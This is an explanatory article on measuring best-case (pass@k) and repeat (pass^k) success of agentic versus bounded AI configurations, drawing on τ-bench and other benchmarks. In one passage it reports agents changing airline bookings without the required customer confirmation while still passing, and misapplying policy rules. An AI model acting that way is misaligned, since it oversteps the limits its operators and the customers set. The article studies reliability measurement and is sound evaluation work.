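# Best-case and repeat success when comparing agentic and bounded AI configurations

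## What is being compared, and why is one run not enough?

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, usually by drawing each fragment from a probability distribution over possible continuations. On its own it cannot look up a reservation or issue a refund. Developers who want it to do such work surround it with software that gives it instructions (the prompt), runs functions at its request (tools), and passes the results back. A *configuration*, or arm, is a model together with the code, prompts, tools and control flow around it. A success rate always describes the whole configuration. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the surrounding software a harness and treats the harness and model together as the thing being tested.

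In an *agentic configuration*, the model decides at run time which step to take next and when to stop. In a *bounded configuration*, code or a fixed procedure sets the order of steps, and the model fills in limited parts. Both can use the same model. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang made this distinction in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, where they called the two kinds "agents" and "workflows". They called both "agentic systems", a broader use of "agentic" than the one here. They advised that workflows give predictability and consistency on well-defined tasks, while agents suit problems that need flexibility but cost more and risk compounding errors.

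That advice can be generalized into a hypothesis that autonomy raises the best result a system can achieve but makes that result less repeatable. Testing this requires care about what counts as success and how many times each system is run.

### One booking, two configurations

Suppose an airline customer holds a basic economy ticket and wants a later flight. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates requests like this one, with a second language model playing the customer and an invented database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The airline's written policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets. Other tickets can change flights if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same, and any ticket, including basic economy, can move to another cabin if the customer pays the difference. Before changing the database, the agent must list the details and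 get an explicit yes. In this case, the agent should refuse the change and offer whatever the policy does permit, such as cancelling and rebooking, which has its own conditions. The function that updates flights does not check the basic economy rule, and the policy text includes a warning to the agent about this.

Yao and colleagues tested agentic configurations. The prompt contains the whole policy, and the model has 13 tools, six of which write to the database. At every turn the model chooses whether to write to the customer or call a tool, up to a limit of 30 actions. It may fetch the reservation first or start by talking to the customer. It may take the cabin class into account, or it may fail to apply the rule halfway through a long conversation and call the update function, which will still make the change.

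For a bounded configuration on the same model, a programmer writes the procedure once. The code asks for the user and reservation numbers and calls the model only to extract them from the customer's reply. It then fetches the reservation and checks whether the cabin field is "basic economy". If it is, the code takes the refusal branch, and the model only words the refusal politely. Otherwise, the model turns a request such as "something after lunch on Friday" into a search, and the code lists the flights, asks the customer to confirm, and only then writes to the database. Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a general framework of this kind in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, in which the model handles limited sub-tasks and never chooses the path. They argue for it on the grounds that a model can break a rule written in its prompt but can't get around the same rule when it is a line of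 code that raises an error.

The procedure in a bounded configuration covers only what the programmer foresaw. It may fail immediately if a customer sends one message to move a flight, add a bag and complain about last month's delay. An agentic configuration might handle that message, because the model can put together a sequence of steps that nobody wrote down. Schluntz and Zhang recommend agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

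Fixing the path does not make a bounded configuration repeat itself exactly, either. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) used a fixed pipeline to translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. The pipeline ran the same tools in the same order every time, but the translations could still differ between runs because a model wrote them. Similarly, the model in the booking example can still misread "Friday". A comparison should therefore measure repeatability in both arms.

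Real systems mostly lie somewhere between the two. According to the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), many production systems are state machines, in which the developer sets the steps and the permitted moves between them, and the model makes local decisions inside that structure. Designs differ in which decisions they take away from the model. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, used the same airline tasks and let the model choose among its tools, but code withholds every tool that writes to the database until the customer's latest message contains a yes. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, did roughly the reverse, using explicit rules to control the order of steps and letting an agent act freely inside each one. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a separate component, JEV, picks the next action, and the language model only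 supplies the details or the wording.

Even a single mechanism can constrain an agent more or less strongly. The system in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) keeps a record of what the agent has done and still has to do. It can show the agent this record as a checklist, use it to give a directive on every turn, or use it in a gate that refuses bookings that break the rules. "Agentic" and "bounded" are best read as the two ends of this range, and a useful comparison states which decisions moved from the model into code.

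A fair comparison also keeps everything else the same. Lwin and Kumar gave both of their arms the same models, prompts, tools and source programs, and changed only who controlled execution. The machines should match too. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between its most and least generously resourced machine set-ups. An agentic arm on a fast server and a bounded arm on a slow one could differ by that much even if their designs made no difference.

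### Tasks, trials and the chance of a pass

A *task* is one problem with a pass or fail check. In τ-bench the check compares the final database with the only outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and looks for required information in the agent's messages. It does not examine how the agent reached that outcome, so an agent can pass after breaking the policy or fail after serving the customer well. Sikaroudi ran the benchmark's standard agent against simulated customers who pushed back when it asked them to confirm. In one run the agent made changes without the required confirmation in 13 tasks, and 8 of those still passed because the final database was correct. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better.

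A *trial* is one complete, independent attempt at a task from a fresh starting state. In the booking example, each trial starts with the database restored to its original contents and an empty conversation. Between trials, the customer may phrase the request differently and the model may take different steps.

The central quantity is therefore the *per-task success probability*, p, which is the chance that a given configuration passes a given task in one trial. It depends on both the configuration and the task. The same booking may have p = 0.9 under one configuration and p = 0.5 under another, and one configuration will have a high p on some bookings and a low p on others. We can't observe p directly, but we can estimate it by running repeated trials and dividing the number of passes by the number of trials. The estimate becomes more precise only slowly as trials are added. Even after 40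 trials, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for a task whose true p is 0.5. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times with gpt-4-turbo, a model of that time, and found per-task success rates across the whole range from 0 to 1.

A single trial leaves far more uncertainty. Suppose a configuration passes the booking task once. A task with p = 0.99 produces a pass nearly every time, and a task with p = 0.3 does so three times in ten. Someone who thought the two values equally likely beforehand should now put about 77% on 0.99 (0.99/1.29) and 23% on 0.3 (0.30/1.29). Few airlines would trust a configuration with their reservations given a 23% chance that it fails seven times in ten. A failure would have been more informative than a pass, since a task with p = 0.99 fails only once in a hundred trials.

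Average p over all the tasks in a test and the result is *pass@1*, the ordinary success rate:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N, for N tasks.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers run an agent once per task and report the fraction of tasks it solved. That fraction is an estimate of pass@1, and running the same configuration on the same tasks again would probably give a slightly different one.

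### How far off can one run be?

Suppose a configuration's true pass@1 is 60%, and a developer runs it once on each of 100 tasks. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the resulting score and the true value. Each task scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging 100 independent results divides the variance by 100, giving 0.0024. The square root of that is 0.049, so the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points. Roughly two in three such runs will score between 55% and 65%, and about one in twenty will fall outside 50% to 70%.

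Now the developer wants to compare two configurations, each scoring about 60% on its own sample of 100 tasks. Both scores have sampling error, and the variances add: 0.0024 + 0.0024 = 0.0048. The square root is 0.069, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6.9 points.

If the agentic configuration comes out five points ahead, its lead is less than three quarters of one standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points behind to 19 points ahead, so either configuration could be the better one. Even if the two were equally good, a gap of at least five points in one direction or the other would appear in about half of such comparisons, so this result gives a developer little basis for choosing between them.

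Published comparisons are often smaller than this one. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, so the standard error is about 7 points for one score and nearly 10 for the difference between two. In Sikaroudi's single run with gpt-4.1, the gated configuration passed 22 of the 50 tasks and the standard agent passed 20, which he correctly reports as no significant difference.

In a small test, one task can account for the whole lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a case in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, with an advantage of 0.300 on one of them. If the five tasks count equally, that task added 0.060 to the overall lead, so the leading configuration was slightly behind on the other four combined. The sensible response, and the one taken there, was to run everything again, three times per configuration.

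The figure of 4.9 points combines luck in which 100 tasks were in the test, out of all the bookings the system might meet, with luck in how each trial turned out. Rerunning the same 100 tasks leaves only the second kind, whose size depends on how much p varies between tasks. If every task has p = 0.6, the score's standard deviation from run to run is still 4.9 points. If half the tasks have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.9, it is about 3.9. If 60 tasks always pass and 40 always fail, it is zero. Actual tests fall in between; the run-to-run deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 coding tasks are all somewhat smaller than the simple formula gives.

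A score that barely changes between runs is therefore good evidence about those tasks but much weaker evidence about next month's bookings. The 6.9 points for a difference likewise applies when the two configurations are tested on separate samples of tasks. Giving both the same tasks usually lowers that figure, by an amount that depends on how often they pass or fail the same ones.

### Can it ever do this, or will it do this every time?

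The spread of p also matters because configurations with the same pass@1 can differ in reliability. Compare a configuration with p = 0.6 on every task with one that always passes 60 of 100 booking tasks and never passes the other 40. Both have a pass@1 of 60%, so measuring pass@1 more precisely would not distinguish them. The first can complete any of the bookings on some runs, but a customer can rely on it for none of them, whereas they can rely on the second for 60.

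Whether the difference matters depends on whether the deployer needs the system to succeed at least once or every time. A programmer who can run ten attempts at a bug fix, test them all and keep one that works needs a single success. The airline needs success every time, because the customer makes one call and the change either respects the policy or breaks it. Anthropic describes tests that are first used to answer "Can we do this at all?" and later, once the pass rate is high, "Can we still do this reliably?" *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, puts the two concerns under separate headings, task completion and reliability.

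Each question has its own measure. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k pass. An agentic configuration might score higher on pass@k and a bounded one on pass^k, or the same configuration might score higher on both. The remaining questions are when each outcome occurs and how much testing it takes to tell them apart.

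## What do pass@k and pass^k measure?

Pass@k comes from research on models that write programs. In 2019 Kulal and colleagues had a model turn pseudocode into code. They generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one program passed the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the same measure for Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote Python functions. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems, each with automatic checks on the function's output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

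A score like 70.2% is only useful to someone who can tell which of the 100 attempts works. Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to an oracle that knows the tests picking the best attempt. With a version of Codex that had extra training, picking this way among 100 attempts solved 77.5% of the problems. Picking without the tests, by choosing the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, solved 44.5%. A single attempt solved 37.7%, so most of the gain from 100 attempts depended on having the tests.

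In the τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") for work that has to go right every time, such as customer service.

### The two formulas

Take one task with per-task success probability p. A trial fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. All k pass with probability p^k. Averaging over the tasks gives the two measures:

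pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

At k = 1 both equal pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the configuration can pass at all, and pass^k falls towards the share that it never fails. Both formulas require independent trials, so multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if one server outage makes all k trials fail.

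Chen and colleagues report how often a 12-billion-parameter Codex model solves each of three HumanEval problems in a single attempt. The probability is 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing certain elements of a list, and 0.005 for decoding a scrambled string. The table applies the two formulas to these probabilities with k = 10.

| Problem | p | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
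| Add one to each number | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.349 |
| Sum certain elements | 0.170 | 0.845 | 0.000 |
| Decode a string | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.116 |

The model usually gets the middle problem wrong but will probably solve it at least once in ten tries, so the problem scores high on pass@10 and close to zero on pass^10. Even the easy problem, which the model passes nine times in ten, has only about a one in three chance of ten passes in a row.

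The p values can also change with the developer's settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each fragment of text. For a smaller Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Tuning a configuration for pass@k may therefore lead to different settings than tuning it for a single attempt.

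### τ-bench's original results

In June 2024 Yao and colleagues reported results for 12 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, passing 61.2% of trials on the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks, but its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation between trials could come from the customer's wording. Pass^8 here estimates how often an agent handles the same request correctly in all eight of eight different conversations.

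These figures are now of historical interest because the models are more than two years old, and in 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

To study failures, Yao and colleagues took one GPT-4o trial of each retail task, and 65.2% passed, four points above the main result. They blamed 36 of the 40 failures on the agent. In 55% of those, it used a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong information. In 25% it made a wrong decision, usually by misapplying a rule, and in 19% it left part of the request undone. When they removed the written policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's score fell by 22.4 points on the airline tasks but only 4.4 on the retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense.

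### Why the average success rate is not enough

Raising the overall success rate to the power k can underestimate pass^k. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, this gives 0.612^8, or about 2%, but the measured pass^8 was roughly twelve times that.

The shortcut would be right if every task had p = 0.612. Suppose instead that there are two tasks, with p = 0.9 and p = 0.3. The average is 0.6, and 0.6² is 0.36. Pass^2 is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. The difference of 0.09 is exactly the variance of p between the two tasks, and this holds in general:

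pass^2 = (pass@1)² + variance of p across tasks

For larger k the gap has no formula this short, but its sign never changes. The curve p^k bends upwards, so the average of p^k is at least the kth power of the average p. The same argument applied to failures shows that the shortcut overstates pass@k. In the HumanEval table, where the average p is 0.358, the shortcut gives 0.00003 for pass^10 and 0.988 for pass@10, while the correct values are 0.116 and 0.631.

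Pass^k also can't exceed pass@1, because p^k is never greater than p. GPT-4o's pass^8 therefore had to lie between 2% and 61.2%. A value near 25% would result if, for example, the model always passed a quarter of the tasks and passed each of the others about 48% of the time. Many other mixtures would give the same value, so per-task results are worth publishing alongside the averages.

The shortcut, (pass@1)^k, is the chance that the system correctly serves k customers whose tasks are drawn at random. Pass^k is the chance that it gets one randomly drawn task right in all k attempts. On *τ-bench*, 0.612^8 is the chance of getting eight random retail requests right, while the measured pass^8 is the chance of getting one random request right eight times. An airline might care about either, but it shouldn't use one to estimate the other.

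### Estimating the measures from a few trials

Both formulas need p, and a developer has only c passes in n trials of each task. Suppose the rebooking task passes 7 times out of 10, and the developer wants pass^3. The obvious method is to plug the observed rate into the formula, which gives 0.7³ = 0.343. A better estimate is the chance that three different trials, picked at random from the ten on record, all passed:

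7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 = 0.292

Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(10,3) = 120 ways to choose three trials, and C(7,3) = 35 of them contain only passes, which gives 35/120 = 0.292 again. The general estimators for one task are:

pass^k: C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

For pass@3, only one of the 120 sets contains only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 1/120 = 0.992. Plugging 0.7 into the formula gives 0.973. The final score averages the per-task estimates.

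These estimators are unbiased, meaning that their average over many repetitions of the whole experiment would approach the true value. Chen and colleagues prove this for pass@k with algebra, but there is a quicker argument. Any particular set of three trials has probability p³ of containing only passes, and the estimate is the fraction of all 120 sets that do, so its expected value is also p³. The overlap between sets affects how noisy the estimate is but not its expected value.

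The plug-in method amounts to drawing the three trials with replacement, so it can count the same lucky pass two or three times. With few trials the error is large. Take a task with p = 0.5, and run it five times to estimate pass^5. The true value is 0.5⁵ = 0.031. The plug-in estimate depends on how many of the five trials pass:

| Passes out of 5 | Probability | Plug-in estimate | Contribution to the average |
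|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.328 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.078 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.188 | below 0.001 | 0.000 |

The contributions add up to 0.110, about three and a half times the true value. Most of the excess comes from runs with four passes, which get substantial credit even though one attempt failed. Adding tasks doesn't remove this bias, because the plug-in estimate is too high on average for every task with p strictly between 0 and 1.

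The bias also depends on the number of trials, which matters when two arms have different budgets. With 50 trials instead of five, the plug-in estimate for the same task averages about 0.038. A developer who ran an expensive agentic arm five times per task and a cheap bounded arm 50 times could see a clear difference in pass^5 between two equally good configurations. For pass@k, the bias is in the other direction. Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in method consistently underestimates pass@k, that the gap doesn't fully close even with more than 5k trials, and that a model can seem to improve just because it has more samples.

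Both methods are in use. Schmid's short tutorial *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) uses the unbiased formula for pass@k but (c/n)^k for pass^k. In his example of 70 passes in 100 trials, the difference is small, with a pass^k of 0.343 instead of the unbiased 0.339. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in multi-turn conversations, uses the unbiased formula for pass^k. The unbiased estimators need at least k trials per task. With exactly k trials, the pass^k estimate for a task is 1 if every trial passed and 0 otherwise, so a precise score requires many tasks or extra trials.

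### Is pass^k a measure of consistency?

Pass^k depends on both success rate and consistency, so a low value could be due to either a low success rate or inconsistent results. For example, a configuration that fails every trial of every task is perfectly consistent, but its pass^k is zero.

Dividing by the success rate reduces its influence. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench's successor to Southeast Asian languages, reports pass^3 / pass@1. If a randomly chosen task has just passed, this ratio is the chance that its next two trials will also pass. For GPT-4o's original retail results, the equivalent ratio at k = 8 is at most 0.41. The ratio gives no information about tasks that always fail, and it is undefined for an arm that never passes.

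*Outcome consistency* treats success and failure alike. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define it as:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the observed pass rate of a task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if it always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time.

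This formula is also a plug-in. Five trials can't split evenly between passes and failures, so even a task with p = 0.5 never scores 0, and its score averages 0.20 over many repetitions. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the similarity over all pairs of runs. For pass-or-fail outcomes, this is the share of pairs that end alike, and the estimate is unbiased. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives an unbiased estimate of outcome consistency. With 7 passes in 10 trials, 21 pairs consist of two passes and 3 of two failures, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree and the corrected score is 0.07, compared with 0.16 from the plug-in formula.

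The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, is older and comes from research on the reliability of measurements, such as whether two clinicians give a patient the same score. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, apply it to repeated agent trials:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The between-task variance σ_b² is the variance of p across tasks. The within-task variance σ_w² is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, which measures how much results vary when the same task is run repeatedly. An ICC near 1 means that nearly all the variation in results comes from differences in task difficulty. One suggested guideline treats values above 0.75 as good reliability and values below 0.50 as poor.

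Four invented configurations show that the measures can give sharply different results. The first two are the pair with equal pass@1 from the previous section. The values are true values, with no sampling error.

| Configuration | pass@1 | pass^3 | Outcome consistency | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every task with p = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Always passes 60 tasks in 100, never the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
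| Passes every task with p = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Never passes | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined |

The third configuration has the highest pass@1 and pass^3 of the four. Its ICC is zero because every task is equally hard for it, so there is no between-task variance. An ICC therefore depends on both the configuration and the set of tasks, and adding a few impossible tasks would raise it without changing the configuration.

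Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of general assistants with three levels of difficulty. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time with an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent as well as more capable. But their variance figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, which gives GPT-4o the higher outcome consistency, at roughly 0.83 against 0.62. GPT-4o fails these questions so regularly that predicting another failure is nearly always correct. Its ICC is low because its pass rate hardly differs between questions.

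On FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several documents, GPT-5 with search was more accurate than GPT-4o with search but less repeatable by both ICC and within-task variance. GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy of eight set-ups, 77.3%, and the lowest ICC, 0.496, with a within-task variance of about 0.09. GPT-4o with search scored 63.5%, with an ICC of 0.735 and a variance of about 0.06. The sample was only 50 questions.

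ICC estimates from few trials are also too high. GPT-4o's ICC on the easiest GAIA questions fell from 0.648 with two trials per question to 0.561 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the drop to regression to the mean, but most of it follows from their formula, which uses the variance of the observed task averages as the between-task variance, σ_b². Those averages include some within-task noise, and they include more of it when each task has fewer trials. Working backwards from the 64-trial figures gives an ICC of about 0.64 at two trials, close to the observed 0.648. Comparing an ICC from eight trials with one from 64 therefore has the same problem as comparing plug-in pass^k scores from different numbers of trials.

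A variance split can also compare configurations rather than tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks and varied the information they received, their time limit, the size of the model and two other settings, for 432 configurations per task. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeat runs of the same configuration, more than from all the configuration changes combined.

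### Same result, different route

Two runs can both succeed while taking different approaches to the task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with *trajectory consistency*, which has two versions that each compare every pair of runs of the same task.

The distributional version compares only how often each type of action occurs. For each pair, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two sets of proportions that ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. The sequential version also accounts for order. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other (the edit distance) and divides that by the length of the longer list. In both versions, the score is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs and tasks.

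In the booking example, one run might fetch the customer's record, fetch the reservation, search for flights and update the booking. Another might fetch the reservation before the customer's record, then continue in the same way. Both runs take each action in the same proportion, so the distributional score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes one deletion and one insertion, so the edit distance is 2 out of 4 and the sequential score is 0.5. Both runs changed the booking correctly. Raj and colleagues treat both distances as special cases of a more general method and suggest giving more weight to differences late in a run, since early differences may only reflect an agent gathering information.

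*Resource consistency* covers cost, time and the number of calls to the model or tools. For each resource, the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean, and:

resource consistency = exp(−average CV)

If each resource typically varies by a quarter of its mean, the score is exp(−0.25), or about 0.78.

These measures are useful for auditing and budgeting, but a comparison of agentic and bounded arms should not use trajectory consistency as evidence of reliable outcomes. A bounded configuration's runs look alike by design, whether or not they succeed. An agentic configuration may score lower on trajectory consistency because it takes several valid routes to the same correct booking. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied routes can be desirable in open-ended work and suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the total there.

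### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each of the 165 GAIA validation tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors five times. They set the temperature to zero for models that supported it, and warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

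Besides consistency, the study measured robustness (whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (whether it breaks rules, and how badly). The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions and keeps safety separate, because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

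Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and pass@k was much higher than pass^k. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more reliable than other models, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

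The project's live results page, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists 13 agents. Their outcome consistency ranges from 0.31 to 0.77, while their distributional trajectory scores range only from 0.82 to 0.89. One of the agents at the top of the trajectory range has an outcome consistency of only 0.35, so a similar mix of actions evidently doesn't guarantee a similar result.

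Plug-in bias inflates these scores because they come from five runs. If every task ran five times, removing the bias would lower the range to roughly 0.14 to 0.71. The agents would stay in the same order but would be further from perfect consistency than the published figures suggest. With 26 tasks, an agent's score moves by almost 0.04 when a single task changes from a near-even split to the same result every time, so small differences between agents mean little.

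A more surprising finding was that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Princeton's *Key Findings*, the project's own summary, puts this down to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes their runs vary more. That may be part of it, but steady failure also raises outcome consistency. On the airline tasks, an agent with 32.1% accuracy had the second-highest outcome consistency, 0.69, while one with 78.5% accuracy scored 0.50. Outcome consistency and pass@1 together determine pass^2:

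pass^2 = pass@1 − (1 − outcome consistency) / 4

With the five-run bias corrected, pass^2 is about 22% for the less accurate agent and about 63% for the more accurate one. An airline that needs the same booking handled correctly twice would choose the more accurate agent, despite its lower consistency score.

All 15 models ran in agentic configurations. On GAIA, each model worked in a loop of reasoning and action with web browsing, code execution and file tools. Rabanser and colleagues used one set-up per benchmark and list this as a limitation, since other set-ups could produce quite different reliability profiles. They suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier on τ-bench because its tasks are more structured. Their study can't show whether adding structure to the configuration has the same effect, because it tested only agentic configurations.

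## When does the choice of measure change which configuration wins?

Pass@k and pass^k weight the same per-task success probabilities (p) differently, so they can rank two configurations in opposite orders, depending on how each configuration's successes are distributed across tasks. If two configurations have the same pass@1, the one with roughly the same p on every task has the higher pass@k, while the one with p near 1 on some tasks and near 0 on the rest has the higher pass^k. This can be proved algebraically for k = 2 and usually holds for larger k, with some exceptions.

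### Two attempts

For a single task, pass@2 is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², and pass^2 is p². Adding them cancels the p² and leaves 2p. Averaging over all the tasks gives:

pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × pass@1

Pass@2 and pass^2 add up to twice pass@1, so if two arms have equal pass@1 and one leads on pass^2, it trails by the same amount on pass@2. The arm whose p varies more across tasks leads on pass^2, because pass^2 equals (pass@1)² plus the variance of p. For example, the two configurations from the first section both have a pass@1 of 60%. The one with p = 0.6 on every task has a pass@2 of 84% and a pass^2 of 36%. The one that always passes 60 tasks in 100 and never passes the others scores 60% on both measures.

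The identity is also useful when pass@1 differs. If an agentic arm leads a bounded one by 5 points on pass@1, its leads on pass@2 and pass^2 must add up to 10 points. It therefore has to win at least one of them, and if it trails by 3 points on pass^2, it leads by 13 on pass@2. The bounded arm can win pass^2 only if its p varies enough across tasks to make up for its lower average:

extra variance of p > (pass@1 of the leader)² − (pass@1 of the other arm)²

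If pass@1 is 60% for the agentic arm and 50% for the bounded arm, the bounded arm needs 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 more variance in per-task success rates to match the agentic arm on passing both of two attempts. That is a lot, because an arm with a pass@1 of 50% can have a variance of at most 0.25, which it reaches only by always passing half the tasks and never passing the other half.

### More than two attempts

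If two tasks both have p = 0.5 and those values change to 0.3 and 0.7, pass@1 stays at 50%, but pass^5 rises from 3.1% to 8.5% and pass@5 falls from 96.9% to 91.5%. The curve p⁵ is steeper at higher values of p, so raising one task to 0.7 adds more to pass^5 than lowering the other to 0.3 takes away. The chance that all five attempts fail rises for the same reason, which lowers pass@5. Spreading the values further apart around the same mean continues to raise pass^k and lower pass@k.

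One way to check two real arms is to sort each arm's tasks from lowest to highest p and compare the lists position by position. If pass@1 is equal and the lists cross only once, the arm that is lower at the bottom and higher at the top has the higher pass^k and the lower pass@k for every k from 2 upwards. Its gains and losses in p are equal in total, but the gains all lie above the crossing point, where the curve p^k is steeper, so they raise pass^k by more than the losses lower it.

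If the lists cross more than once, the rule can fail. In a constructed example with 100 tasks, arm A has p = 0.9 on 20 tasks and 0.4 on the other 80, while arm B has p = 0.1 on 20 tasks and 0.6 on the other 80. Both have a pass@1 of 50% and a pass^2 of 29%, so by the identity they also tie on pass@2. At k = 3, arm A is better on both measures, with a pass@3 of 82.7% against 80.3% and a pass^3 of 19.7% against 17.3%. If A's lower value drops from 0.4 to 0.39, A falls behind on pass@1 (49.2% against 50%) but is still better on both measures at k = 3. An arm can therefore have lower single-attempt success but higher best-case and repeat success at k = 3, which is impossible at k = 2.

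As k grows very large, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that an arm can pass at all, and pass^k approaches the share that it never fails. An arm can lead on either share, both or neither. In practice p may never be exactly 1, in which case pass^k shrinks towards zero for both arms. The arm with the highest p on any single task then eventually leads on pass^k, because small differences in p compound. At k = 50, an arm with p = 0.98 on a task has a 36% chance of passing it every time, compared with 8% at p = 0.95.

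The choice of measure cannot change which arm wins if one arm has a higher success rate p on every task. Both pass@k and pass^k increase with p, so that arm wins on both for every k. The same holds if the arm loses some individual tasks but is ahead at every position when each arm's success rates are sorted. In both cases, the measure affects only the size of the lead.

### A constructed example with 100 tasks

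This example uses invented numbers to show how a reversal works. An airline tests two configurations of the same model on 100 booking requests. The bounded configuration follows a procedure that covers 55 of the requests, and it completes each of those with probability p = 0.98. It never completes the other 45 (p = 0) because the procedure doesn't cover them. The agentic configuration has p = 0.95 on 30 requests, 0.6 on 50 and 0.05 on the other 20.

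| k | Bounded pass@k | Agentic pass@k | Bounded pass^k | Agentic pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 59.5% | 53.9% | 59.5% |
| 2 | 55.0% | 73.9% | 52.8% | 45.1% |
| 5 | 55.0% | 84.0% | 49.7% | 27.1% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 88.0% | 44.9% | 18.3% |

The agentic arm wins by 5.6 points on a single attempt (pass@1), but the bounded arm leads on pass^k from k = 2 onward. The order reverses at k = 2 because the bounded arm's success rate p varies more across tasks, with a variance of 0.238 compared with 0.097 for the agentic arm. This difference of 0.141 exceeds the 0.064 needed to offset the agentic arm's lead in pass@1.

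The 50 requests with p = 0.6 account for most of the reversal. They contribute 30 points to the agentic arm's pass@1. Their contribution rises to 49.5 points on pass@5, because a deployer who can retry and recognize a correct result gets nearly all of them done, and falls to only 3.9 points on pass^5, because almost none of them give a deployer five correct results in a row.

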